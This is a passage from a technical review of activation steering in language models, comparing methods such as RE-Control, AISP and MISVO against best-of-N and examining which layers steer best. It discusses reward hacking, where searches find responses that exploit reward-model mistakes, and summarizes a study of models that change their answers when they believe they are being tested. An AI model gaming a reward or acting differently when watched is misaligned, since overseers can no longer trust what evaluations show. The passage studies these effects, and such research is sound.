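| After the MLP ("skip-layer") | Unembedding only |

In Qwen, skip-layer reduced accuracy to about the level of the last-layer vector. Skip-attention kept more than half of the original gain. That result alone isn't enough to attribute the gain to the MLP, because the last-layer vector bypasses the MLP and still achieves two thirds of the original gain.

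In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained a new vector to add between attention and the MLP. With sampling, it scored 38.8, compared with 36.9 for the vector added before attention and 29.4 for the one added after the MLP. The MLP's response therefore accounts for the whole advantage of adding a vector before attention rather than after the MLP. In Llama, the corresponding scores were 19.9, 20.1 and 14.7.

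Attention does carry part of the original Qwen vector's signal, but only in a trivial way. The missing part of the gain returned when the researchers also added the vector to the input of one attention head's values, which are the vectors that a head averages over earlier positions. The weights in this average add up to 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example,

0.7 × (*v*₁ + *s*) + 0.3 × (*v*₂ + *s*) = 0.7*v*₁ + 0.3*v*₂ + *s*

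The head passes the added vector *s* to the MLP unchanged, no matter where the head attends. In Llama, no single head had this role.

Because the MLP is involved, the vector's effect can depend on the context, unlike a last-layer vector's. In sample texts from Qwen, it still promoted "To" at the start, but it also replaced "solution" with "calculations" in one place and promoted the start of a Python comment or a new line in others. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model from finishing too early.

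The advantage almost disappears with greedy decoding, where the two Qwen vectors score 39.6 and 38.7. The last-layer vector therefore ranks a good token first nearly as often as the vector before it. The earlier vector seems mainly to reduce how often the model samples bad tokens, perhaps by concentrating the distribution.

### What the model could already do

Other changes that teach the model nothing can raise scores by similar amounts. In experiments by Sinii and colleagues, switching unmodified Qwen2.5-Math-7B from sampling to greedy decoding raised its average score from 14.3 to 24.8. Changing the prompt template raised the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, decoded with sampling, from 3.3 to 11.8.

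Vectors also add much less to a model that already answers questions well. Training vectors for all the blocks of Qwen2.5-7B together raised the base model's score from 12.0 to 36.4. The instruction-tuned version scored 35.8 without vectors, and training vectors for it added only three points. Most of the base model's gain therefore matched what ordinary instruction tuning had already achieved.

A higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a vector contains a reasoning ability. The last-layer vector in Qwen is the same for every problem and holds only 3,584 numbers, so the ability to solve a particular problem must come from the model's own weights. To show that a vector does more than help the model start its answer well, an experiment would have to compare it with the best prompt, opening words and decoding method for the same model. With greedy decoding, the last-layer vector in Llama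 gives a lower score than the single opening word "Step".

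## Can searching over these vectors raise the quality of whole responses?

Several methods score whole responses and use the scores to choose which vectors to add to the pre-logit vector *h*. The best of these methods generate hundreds of responses to one prompt and usually find one that scores higher than the best of the same number of ordinary samples. The advantage shrinks when the responses are evaluated with a different measure from the one that guided the search, and the search takes roughly twice as long as drawing the ordinary samples.

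The scores usually come from a reward model, which learns from human preferences to rate a whole response with a single number. These scores have no natural zero, so only differences between scores from the same reward model are meaningful. The standard baseline is best-of-N, which samples N responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Most tests use prompts from SHP, a collection of Reddit questions with pairs of rated comments, or from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

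### Following a learned value function

A reward model rates finished responses, but a steering method has to choose a vector at every token. RE-Control, the method in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), therefore uses a value function *V*, a network of two or three layers that takes *h* as input and estimates the reward of the eventual response.

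To train *V*, they let the unmodified model write responses and score them with the reward model. At the last token of a response, *V* learns to output the reward. At every earlier token, it learns to output its own estimate for the following token, so information about the reward gradually spreads back to the start. When the model answers a new prompt, RE-Control starts with *u* = 0 at each token and repeatedly moves *u* uphill:

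*u* ← *u* + step size × (gradient of *V* at *h* + *u*)

The model then picks the token using *h* + *u*. RE-Control limits the size and number of steps instead of explicitly penalizing large vectors.

Raising *V* doesn't guarantee a better response, because *V* is a kind of probe. It learns which naturally occurring vectors precede high rewards, and some do so because the question was easy or the answer had already gone well. Changing *h* to raise *V* leaves the question just as hard and only shifts the logits by *Wu*, which may favour good or bad tokens.

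*V* must also evaluate states unlike those it was trained on. Entesari and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, warn that unconstrained steering can drive hidden states away from those that occur naturally. This is almost unavoidable at the pre-logit vector, because *h* + *u* almost never lies on the stretched sphere that contains every natural *h*. The unembedding matrix still converts *h* + *u* to logits as usual, but *V*'s estimates may be unreliable.

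Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep the steering procedure and change how *V* learns. Both datasets contain a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, which RE-Control doesn't use. Pref-CTRL adds two terms to the training loss, with *V* evaluated at the last token of each response:

−log σ(*V*(preferred) − *V*(rejected)) + (*V*(generated) − *V*(preferred))²

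σ is the logistic function. The first term trains *V* to score the preferred response above the rejected one. The second keeps *V*'s scores for the model's own response and the preferred response close together, which is meant to prevent over-optimization.

With both terms, average reward rose in all four combinations of two models and two datasets, for example from −2.65 to −2.45 for Vicuna-7B on SHP. Judge models also compared the responses with the ones people had preferred, and the win rate according to GPT-5.1 rose by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The paper marks even the smallest gain as statistically significant, which is hard to believe for a net difference of two prompts in 1,000.

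Win rates from different judges sometimes moved in opposite directions. With only the ranking term, Vicuna's win rate on SHP rose from 66.8% to 72.2% when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge but fell from 53.5% to 50.2% when GPT-5.1 was. Fine-tuning the model's weights with DPO, a standard method, gave a higher GPT-5.1 win rate than Pref-CTRL in all four combinations.

### Averaging random perturbations by reward

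AISP, the method of Kanai and colleagues, needs no value function. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Set the vector *u*ₜ to zero at every position *t* of the response.
2. Draw 32 sets of perturbations. In each set, the vector *v*ₜ is *u*ₜ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every entry.
3. Write one response with each set, adding *v*ₜ to *h* at position *t* and always taking the most probable token.
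4. Score the 32 responses with the reward model.
5. Replace each *u*ₜ with a weighted average of the 32 vectors *v*ₜ, giving more weight to those from high-scoring responses.
6. Return to step 2. After 32 rounds, keep the best of the 1,024 responses.

The weight of a response with reward *r* is proportional to

exp( *r*/λ − ((1 − α)/σ²) Σₜ *u*ₜ · *v*ₜ )

The first term favours high rewards, more strongly when λ is small. The second term discourages vectors that take the search further from the unmodified model, but it has almost no effect because the tuned values of α are between 0.999 and 0.99999. In the first round it is exactly zero because *u* is zero.

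Suppose three responses have rewards of −4, −3 and −2, and λ is 0.3, the value Kanai and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B on SHP. Their weights are 0.1%, 3.4% and 96.4%. The new *u* is almost a copy of the best response's perturbations, including those that made no difference to the text. As λ approaches zero, a single round of AISP becomes best-of-N with randomly perturbed responses.

Picking the best response from those produced by random perturbations alone works about as well as picking the best from ordinary sampling. Kanai and colleagues drew all 1,024 perturbations around zero and kept the best response. This did better than best-of-N with top-p sampling in seven of twelve settings and worse in five.

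AISP and best-of-N sampling are closely related because both randomize the logits. Sampling from the softmax is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest result. AISP instead adds Gaussian noise to *h*, which shifts the logits of tokens with similar rows of *W* by similar amounts. As described earlier, its initial perturbations change the top token at only about 10% of positions. Any consistent advantage over best-of-N must therefore come from the repeated averaging.

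### AISP against best-of-N

The table shows average rewards on SHP, with 1,024 responses per prompt for the first three methods. UltraRM scored all the final responses, including those from searches guided by another reward model, Eurus. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

| Model | Guide | Best-of-N | Random perturbations | AISP | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | UltraRM | −2.38 | −2.30 | −1.39 | −9.28 |
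| Vicuna 7B | UltraRM | −1.78 | −1.94 | −1.46 | −5.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | UltraRM | −3.43 | −3.29 | −2.39 | −9.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | Eurus | −6.42 | −7.22 | −6.17 | −9.62 |
| Vicuna 7B | Eurus | −3.83 | −4.09 | −3.72 | −5.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Eurus | −6.45 | −6.30 | −5.78 | −10.1 |

AISP beat top-p best-of-N in all six settings, and again in all six on HH-RLHF, where the gaps were smaller. Kanai and colleagues describe the gain as up to about 40%, but the scale has no natural zero, so the percentage means little.

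AISP needs many rounds to beat best-of-N. On SHP with Llama 3 8B, it scored lower than best-of-N early in the search. In a separate test with 16 rounds and 512 responses, AISP beat best-of-N in seven settings, tied in two and lost in three. Best-of-N scored −3.81 in that test for Llama 3 8B on SHP, far below the −2.38 it scored in another test with 1,024 responses. Doubling the number of responses would not normally help that much, so the two tests probably differed in other ways too.

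### Does a higher reward mean a better response?

Reward models make mistakes, and a search that optimizes strongly for a high score can find responses that score well because of those mistakes. This is called over-optimization or reward hacking. If the same reward model guides the search and grades the responses, these responses count as successes.

UltraRM graded the searches guided by Eurus, which partly tests whether the gains carry over to a second reward model. Averaged over both datasets, AISP beat best-of-N by 0.53 points when UltraRM also guided the search and by 0.20 when Eurus did. Some of the improvement therefore carried over, though overlapping teams developed the two reward models, and they may share some mistakes.

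Kanai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare AISP's responses with those of best-of-N, using 100 pairs in each of three trials. For Llama 3 8B on SHP with UltraRM, GPT-4 preferred AISP in 51.3% of pairs and best-of-N in 42.0%, and called the rest draws. This lead is modest, even though the reward gap in this setting was one of the largest, and with so few pairs it could be due to chance. Across all twelve settings, AISP led in nine, tied in two and trailed in one, and its average lead was 5 percentage points.

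Even this lead might be too high, because AISP's response always came first according to the paper's prompt template. Judge models can rate an answer higher because of its position, and the only safeguard the paper describes is an instruction to GPT-4 not to do so.

Tasks with a right answer avoid both problems. On Llama 3 8B, with a reward model still guiding the search, AISP solved 67.5% of GSM8K's word problems and best-of-N solved 66.0%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, AISP solved 41.4% and best-of-N solved 34.1%. When responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long, the figures were 43.9% and 39.0%. The methods were practically equal on one of two measures of truthfulness. The programming results are the best evidence that AISP can improve more than the reward model's score.

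### Why RE-Control's results vary so much

Kong and colleagues reported that RE-Control beat other test-time steering methods, but their main comparison on HH-RLHF didn't include best-of-N. In later papers, RE-Control's results vary widely depending on who ran it. Both results in each row below are for Vicuna-7B with UltraRM.

| Dataset | RE-Control as run by Kanai and colleagues | RE-Control as run by Ashrafi and colleagues |
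|---|---|---|
| SHP | −5.67 | −2.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.43 | −5.41 |

Ashrafi and colleagues allowed responses of 256 tokens instead of 128, and each team drew its own 1,000 test prompts. Kanai and colleagues also corrected the way the public code prepared HH-RLHF prompts. These differences could easily change the scores by more than the 0.05 to 0.20 points that separate RE-Control from Pref-CTRL.

RE-Control scored very low with Llama 3 8B (−9.28) because it hardly changed the model. In a separate measurement on 100 SHP prompts, its KL divergence from the unmodified model was only 0.172 for a whole response, and its average reward was −9.30. The comparison is therefore close to one between a single ordinary response and the best of 1,024. In other runs, RE-Control changed the model too much. With Gemma 3 and Eurus on HH-RLHF, it produced almost nothing but repetition, with a diversity score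 of 0.00003 on a scale where 1 means no repeated phrases.

Ashrafi and colleagues found a different ranking. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the win rates on HH-RLHF with Hermes 3 8B were 72.1% for best-of-N, 73.1% for RE-Control and 73.6% for Pref-CTRL. They don't report how many samples best-of-N drew, so we can't tell how strong a baseline it was. Neither paper tests best-of-N on responses sampled with RE-Control.

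### Following the reward gradient

MISVO, the method of Entesari and colleagues, also starts with zero vectors and improves them over several rounds. But it samples its responses from the steered model's probabilities and estimates which direction would raise the average reward, instead of averaging noise. In a round with *K* responses, the gradient at position *t* is

*g*ₜ = (1/*K*) Σᵢ (reward of response *i* − average reward of the others) × (row of its token at *t* − φ)

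where φ is again the average row of *W*, weighted by the steered model's probabilities at that position. A response with an above-average reward makes its own tokens more likely at the same positions, and one with a below-average reward makes them less likely. The update is

*u*ₜ ← *u*ₜ + 0.1 × (*g*ₜ − λ*F*ₜ*u*ₜ)

The second term is the gradient of the Fisher penalty introduced earlier, which estimates the KL divergence from the unmodified model. MISVO estimates *F*ₜ from the responses in the first round, when *u* is still zero, and reuses it in every later round.

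Suppose the toy model writes two responses. One starts with "cat" and has a reward of 1, and the other starts with "the" and has a reward of 0. The two φ terms cancel, and the gradient at the first position is half of (1, 0) − (1, 1), or (0, −0.5). The first update therefore gives *u* = (0, −0.05), which raises the probability of "cat" from 0.244 to 0.253. It also makes "dog" less likely, although neither response starts with it, because the rows for "dog" and "the" have the same second entry.

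Every token in a response gets the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the reward. If all the responses in a round have the same reward, the gradient is zero and the method learns nothing from them.

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with AISP and best-of-N on two tasks. For 500 SHP prompts, Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, both guided the search and scored the results. For 120 programming problems from MBPP+, the reward was the share of unit tests a program passed. Each method generated 256 responses per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. The AISP column for MBPP+ shows the better result from two settings of λ.

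| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (reward) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP (reward) | Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP (reward) | Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP (reward) | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ (tests passed) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| MBPP+ (tests passed) | Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| MBPP+ (tests passed) | Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

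MISVO beat best-of-N on SHP with every model. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.27 points below AISP, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 0.35 across MISVO's three runs. The paper's text says that MISVO leads with all three models on the programming benchmark MBPP+, but its table shows a tie with best-of-N on Llama 3 8B. The gains on the other two models are 3.6 and 2.2 percentage points, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 for MISVO, so the programming results are encouraging but uncertain.

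On MBPP+ too, the same tests guide the search and grade the programs it finds. This is less of a concern than with a reward model, because passing the tests is close to what a user wants. But the scores measure how well each method finds a passing program when the tests are available, not how well the model writes programs without them.

AISP did worse than best-of-N for two of the three models on MBPP+, unlike on HumanEval. The reward scale may be part of the reason. Test scores lie between 0 and 1, so when λ is 1, ignoring the penalty, a perfect program gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that fails every test, which barely favours good programs. When λ is 0.1, the perfect program gets about 22,000 times the weight, so AISP almost copies the best program's noise. Entesari and colleagues also fixed AISP's other two settings, whereas Kanai and colleagues tuned all three.

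### How far the search moves the model

Entesari and colleagues used 100 SHP prompts and 256 responses per prompt for the LFM2.5-1.2B measurements mentioned earlier. The table includes MISVO, AISP, best-of-N and three variants of MISVO's search, one with no penalty and two with other penalties.

| Method | Reward | Total length of vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
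| Same search, no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |
| Same search, KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Same search, length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty reduced the divergence by 71% compared with the same search without a penalty, and the reward was slightly higher. If we take the table at face value, much of the movement in the unpenalized search did not increase the reward.

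The plain penalty on vector length kept the model almost unchanged, and its reward ended 0.5 points below best-of-N. A weaker penalty would have let the vectors grow, so this result doesn't show that penalizing length is a bad idea. The shortfall is also puzzling, because a model with a KL divergence of only 0.92 should do about as well as the original when both write 256 responses. This unexplained gap makes MISVO's lead of 0.7 over best-of-N less convincing, although the larger SHP test found a similar lead of 0.6.

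The direct KL penalty did worse than the Fisher penalty that approximates it, with a lower reward and more than twice the divergence. Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they note that the exact gradient includes each token's effect on all later ones, and that estimates of this effect from a few samples can be very noisy.

AISP's vectors are probably so long because they are mostly accumulated noise. If one response got all the weight in every round, *u* would be the sum of 16 draws of noise. LFM2.5-1.2B has 2,048 numbers in *h*, and the search covers 512 positions with a variance of 0.5, so the length of *u* would be about √(16 × 512 × 2,048 × 0.5), or 2,900. The measured length is close to that, at 2,632, so few of the numbers in *u* can have been selected for their effect on the reward.

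AISP can stay closer to the original model with other settings. Kanai and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the KL divergence from 90.6 to 19.3 and barely changed the reward (−2.13 and −2.12). A much stronger penalty reduced the divergence to 2.98, but the reward fell to −3.37.

Unlike these methods, best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as before, because it only chooses among N samples from the original model. Its KL divergence from that model over whole responses is therefore at most log N, or 5.5 for 256 samples. The table's figures of 47.5 and 303.9 are far above that limit, although they aren't directly comparable because Entesari and colleagues measured them on text from the unsteered model. Steering can find good responses that the original model would almost never write, but it can also find responses that get high reward scores without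 being good. Best-of-N is less likely to return such responses.

Too much searching may make responses worse. In tests by Entesari and colleagues on LFM2.5-1.2B, the average reward of AISP's responses fell in later rounds, while MISVO's rose. The main results don't show this decline because they track the best response so far, which can't get worse. The papers also report diversity, which measures repetition, and coherence, which measures how closely a response is related to its prompt. MISVO's scores on both stayed close to best-of-N's, but a fluent, relevant response can still receive a higher reward than its quality warrants.

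### What the search costs

Entesari and colleagues timed the methods on ten prompts with one H200 graphics processor, again with 256 responses per prompt.

| Model | Measure | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Seconds per prompt | 24.4 | 43.3 | 49.3 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Peak memory (GB) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Seconds per prompt | 79.1 | 195.7 | 167.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Peak memory (GB) | 12.2 | 10.5 | 38.8 |

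Best-of-N can generate all its responses at once, but AISP and MISVO must finish each round before starting the next. In the time MISVO takes, best-of-N could draw about 500 responses instead of 256. Comparisons at equal numbers of responses therefore favour the search methods, and Entesari and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal running time.

Processing several prompts together removes much of AISP's extra running time. With 32 responses per prompt, Kanai and colleagues measured 9.35 seconds per prompt for AISP and 6.83 for best-of-N. Grouping prompts of similar length cut AISP's time to 7.38 seconds.

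AISP and MISVO repeat the whole search for every new prompt. Their vectors belong to particular positions in responses to one prompt, so there is no reason to expect them to help with another. SLOT also discards its vector after each prompt, but fitting it takes three quick steps and no extra responses. RE-Control needs a large dataset to train its value function, but can then use it on new prompts. Ashrafi and colleagues also ran three tests on unfamiliar datasets. In each, Pref-CTRL's value function, without retraining, had a win rate about two points higher than RE-Control's, according to both judges.

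## Does intervening here work better than intervening at an earlier layer?

Adding a single fixed vector here usually doesn't work better than adding it at an earlier layer. In experiments that vary the layer, the best place to add a steering vector is usually between a third and four fifths of the way through the network. But none of these experiments includes the pre-logit vector *h* itself, and some of them put late layers at a disadvantage, for example by using the same strength at every layer.

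### What each place can do

In a standard transformer, adding a vector to *h* can change the next-token probabilities in any way that an earlier intervention can. If the earlier intervention turns *h* into *h*′, adding *u* = *h*′ − *h* gives the same probabilities. An experimenter could reproduce the earlier intervention's effect on a whole response by adding a different *u* at each position.

To match an earlier intervention, *u* would have to change with the text, because adding a fixed vector to the pre-logit vector shifts the logits by the same amount in every context. Adding a vector earlier lets the remaining blocks use it to favor different words in different contexts.

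Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions by writing "A" or "B", and an experimenter wants it to answer "Yes" more often. "Yes" is option A in some questions and option B in others. Just before the last MLP, the state has three entries: how far the model leans towards "Yes" (0 at the start), a 1 if "Yes" is option A, and a 1 if "Yes" is option B. The MLP has two neurons:

- max(0, entry 1 + entry 2 − 1), which raises the logit of "A" by 3 times its value
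- max(0, entry 1 + entry 3 − 1), which raises the logit of "B" by 3 times its value

Adding (1, 0, 0) to this state activates only the neuron for the right letter. A fixed vector added to *h* can't do this.

| Where the vector enters | Change in logit of "A" minus logit of "B" when "Yes" is A | Same change when "Yes" is B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | +3 | −3 |
| At *h* | +3 | +3 |

Earlier layers have a second advantage, because attention carries changes made there to later positions. An experimenter can therefore influence every token of the response by steering only the prompt. But adding vectors to *h* throughout the prompt affects the response only through the prompt's last position, which predicts the first new token.

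The advantages of intervening at *h* are that the effects on the next token are exactly predictable and that searching for a vector takes little compute. As with SLOT, one run over a text is enough to test many candidate vectors. Testing a vector added after the 20th of 28 blocks requires rerunning the last eight blocks for every candidate, and training it requires backpropagating through them. Once the vector is ready, using it takes about the same compute in either place, one addition per position.

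### Emotion steering in Qwen2.5-Omni

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares the best layer for reading an emotion with the best layer for steering towards it. Its main model is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, audio and images. The paper numbers the model's 28 blocks from 0, so layer 27 is the residual stream after the last block, before the final normalization.

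At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average state for neutral inputs from the average state for inputs with a given emotion, then removed the two main directions of variation in the data. They scaled the resulting steering vector to 12% of the length of the residual stream at that layer. The steered model wrote up to 80 tokens for each of 30 neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated how likely the text was to express the emotion.

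| Where the joy vector entered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |
| Layer 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |

Steering at layer 18 has about 7 times the effect of steering at layer 27, but this ratio is unreliable because the effect at layer 27 could be zero. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues describe compares steering at four layers with steering at layer 27 alone. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 to the effect, and steering three more layers adds another 0.40. In absolute terms, then, most of the gap comes from the number of layers steered, although Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to where the vector enters.

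A larger experiment, with 16,800 generated texts, tested steering at each of the 28 layers separately. The best layer was 18 for joy (+0.194), 17 for anger (+0.079) and 20 for sadness (+0.040). The effects were close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. With the emotions combined, steering worked best at layer 19 overall, at layer 18 with a weaker vector, and at layer 20 with the 12% vector.

A linear probe trained to recognize emotions in audio or images and tested on text was most accurate at layer 27, but it had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20. Emotions are therefore almost as readable at the layer where steering works best as they are at the end of the model.

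Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens to track when the word for the target emotion became a likely next token. Its typical rank was in the tens of thousands through layer 22, then jumped to the top at layer 23. They conclude that steering works at layers where the emotion is already stable but the next word isn't yet fixed, and that by layer 27 an added vector can no longer rewrite the logits.

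That last step is wrong, because a vector added after the last block still changes the logits, and a long enough one can put almost any token first. In the reasoning experiments described earlier, a last-layer vector had a large effect on Qwen's mathematics scores. The experiment here shows only that this vector, at this strength, did little at layer 27.

The strength of the intervention may be an important part of the explanation. The final normalization keeps only the stream's direction, and adding a vector with 12% of the stream's length can turn the stream by at most seven degrees. At layer 18 the vector is just as short relative to the stream, but nine more blocks can respond to it. Wang and colleagues tried only two strengths in the sweep and didn't look for the best one at each layer.

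They also didn't add the layer-18 vector at layer 27. Each layer had its own vector, so part of the difference may come from better directions in the middle layers rather than from what the later blocks do.

### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Wang and colleagues repeated the sweep on two other models that process text, audio and images. The last column shows the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers.

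| Model | Blocks | Best probe layer | Best steering layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best probe layer varies a lot, while the best steering layer is between 48% and 74% of the way through each model. But probe accuracy and steering success are positively correlated in all three models, so probe accuracy gives some indication of where to steer. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count reading and steering as separate if this correlation was below 0.30 or if the best layers were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion.

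MiniCPM-o is weak evidence for a common steering zone, because its peak at layer 19 means little if steering barely works in that model. When the researchers steered it towards joy at four layers, the change was +0.022, with an interval that included zero.

They also propose a formula for predicting the best layer:

effect at layer *L* ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, last layer − *L* − τ)

The first factor requires the emotion to be readable at that layer, and the second requires enough blocks to remain after it. With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula predicts a peak at layer 20 for Qwen (correct), 16 for Phi-4 (one too high) and 10 for MiniCPM-o (nine too low). The close predictions for Qwen and Phi-4 are weak evidence for the formula, because it uses two fitted numbers to predict each peak. The second factor is also always zero at the last layer, so the formula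 assumes that steering there can't work.

The results also depend on the choice of judge. In a separate test on 150 prompts, GPT-5.5 scored the four-layer effect at +0.246 for joy but only about +0.02 for anger and sadness, so the layer peaks for those two emotions are less certain than the one for joy.

### Detecting an input and promoting an output

A direction can be easy to read but useless for steering, because a direction that responds to something in the text doesn't necessarily cause the model to write it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) draws this distinction for the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in hidden states. Input features mainly respond to patterns in the text the model is reading, while output features recognizably change what it writes when an experimenter strengthens them.

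Few features scored highly on both measures. When Arad and colleagues discarded the features with low output scores, steering improved by a factor of two to three.

A feature that becomes active whenever the text mentions a funeral might be an excellent detector of sadness, but strengthening it wouldn't necessarily make the model write sad sentences. For that purpose, a feature that raises the logits of "wept" and "grief" would be more useful, even if it detected sadness poorly.

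Late layers should contain many output features, because the last blocks have to convert the state into token scores. An experimenter can check a direction's immediate effect on the output at *h* without generating any text, by looking at the largest entries of *Wu*. But these late directions should promote specific words, whereas with a useful direction in the middle of the network, later blocks can still determine which words are used.

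The distinction may also explain the weak result at layer 27 in Qwen2.5-Omni. Wang and colleagues made their vectors from the model's states, averaged over all positions, as it processed emotional text, audio or visual material. At the last layer, such a vector mostly reflects the model's next-token predictions for that material. The predicted tokens may differ from those that would make a reply to a neutral prompt sound joyful. One could test this explanation by building a last-layer vector from the rows of *W* for joyful words and checking whether it works better.

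### Every layer, one token at a time

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a more favourable picture of late layers. To build a vector for a concept such as joy, evil or medicine, the study averages each layer's states over 500 model-written texts that express the concept, then subtracts the average for texts without it. It steers Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3-8B towards joy at each layer in turn, changing only the last token's state. It then measures how the next-token probabilities change as the vector gets longer.

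The study also compares early, middle and last layers across more models and concepts, but it doesn't identify a best layer. Strong vectors at early layers often promoted words unrelated to the concept. From the middle layers onwards, the words fitted better. For joy, they included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". At the last layer, most of the promoted words still fitted the concept.

This seems to conflict with the near-zero effect at layer 27 in Qwen2.5-Omni, but the two experiments differ in important ways. The lists of promoted words come from vectors 200 times as long as the difference between the two averages, long enough to make the output nearly independent of the prompt. These vectors are also derived from text written to express the concept, so at the last layer they should point towards words that such text uses. Promoting a joyful next token doesn't necessarily make the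 whole reply joyful.

The study's theory also happens to describe *h* better than it describes the middle layers. It assumes a simplified model that multiplies a vector by an output matrix and applies the softmax, with nothing in between. If *u* is the difference between the average *h* in two sets of texts, then adding α*u* gives token *z* the probability

*p*′(*z*) ∝ *p*(*z*) exp(α*M*(*z*))

where *M*(*z*) is the token's average log-probability in the first set minus its average in the second. A token gains probability only while its *M* is above the average *M* under the steered distribution. That average rises with α, so most of the tokens that gain at first eventually lose again. Only tokens with the highest *M* keep gaining.

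The toy model shows the same pattern with *u* = (−1, 1), which shifts the logits of "dog" and "ran" by 1, "the" by 0 and "cat" by −1. Adding half of *u* raises the probability of "the" from 0.662 to 0.686, but adding twice *u* lowers it to 0.476.

When the intervention was at the final layer of the real models, the tokens that dominated at high strength were generally those with extreme *M*, as the theory predicts. This was not generally true at intermediate layers. The rise and fall appeared at all depths, which is a good reason to tune the strength separately for each layer, because one fixed strength might be near the peak for one layer and far beyond it for another.

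Adding the vector at an early, middle or late layer raised the loss on a million tokens of web text, whichever direction it moved the model. For a well-trained model, the theory predicts that this increase is approximately α² times half the average variance of *M* when α is small. The same variance determines the approximate KL divergence caused by a small change to *h*.

To judge longer text, the study sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. Results were erratic at early layers, while at later layers the concept's measured presence more often rose smoothly with the strength of the intervention. But the study told the judge to count any related word as a success, even in a sentence that made no sense, so these curves don't show which layer gives the best text.

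### A sweep judged on long responses

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied models saying that they are being tested, a behaviour with no obvious list of associated words. They made a vector at each layer from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an evaluator. They then steered four models on 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and allowed up to 2,048 tokens per response.

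GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being tested). Without steering, average scores were between 0.03 and 0.07.

| Model | Largest increase, approximately | Layers judged | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5 | Every fourth, 0 to 32 | 36 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.7 | Every fourth, 0 to 28 | 32 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.2 | A selection from 22 to 40 | 64 |
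| Qwen3-32B | Irregular | Every second, 0 to 62 | 64 |

In Qwen3-8B, intervening had a strong effect only within a narrow band of layers. Results from earlier training stages of Olmo 3 suggest that such bands can form during training. The responsive layers were scattered in the base models, but after fine-tuning on example responses, there were fewer of them and their positions were more stable.

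Heidari and colleagues compared layers more fairly than the emotion study did, because they tried up to ten nonzero strengths at each layer. Their strongest vectors were as long as the average hidden state, about eight times the relative length that Wang and colleagues used. Vectors this long can also make a model fail, and Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength.

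Here, too, a direction could change the model's output without predicting it well. The probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations, but a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer, roughly the same as for random directions. Adding the probe direction to the state nevertheless changed what the models wrote.

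We can't tell from the sweep whether intervening at the last layer would have worked, because the judged layers stop at least one block before the end in every model. The size of the effects also depends on the judge's instructions. With looser instructions, GPT-5.4 gave positive scores to 57–67% of unsteered responses from the fine-tuned Olmo models, compared with 3–6% with stricter ones. Most of the extra positives the researchers examined were ordinary reasoning about instructions or roles.

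### The best layer depends on the input

So far each sweep has looked for one best layer per model or behaviour. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, found that the best layer varies between questions about the same behaviour. They tested 13 behaviours, such as willingness to accept a new goal, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Their measure was

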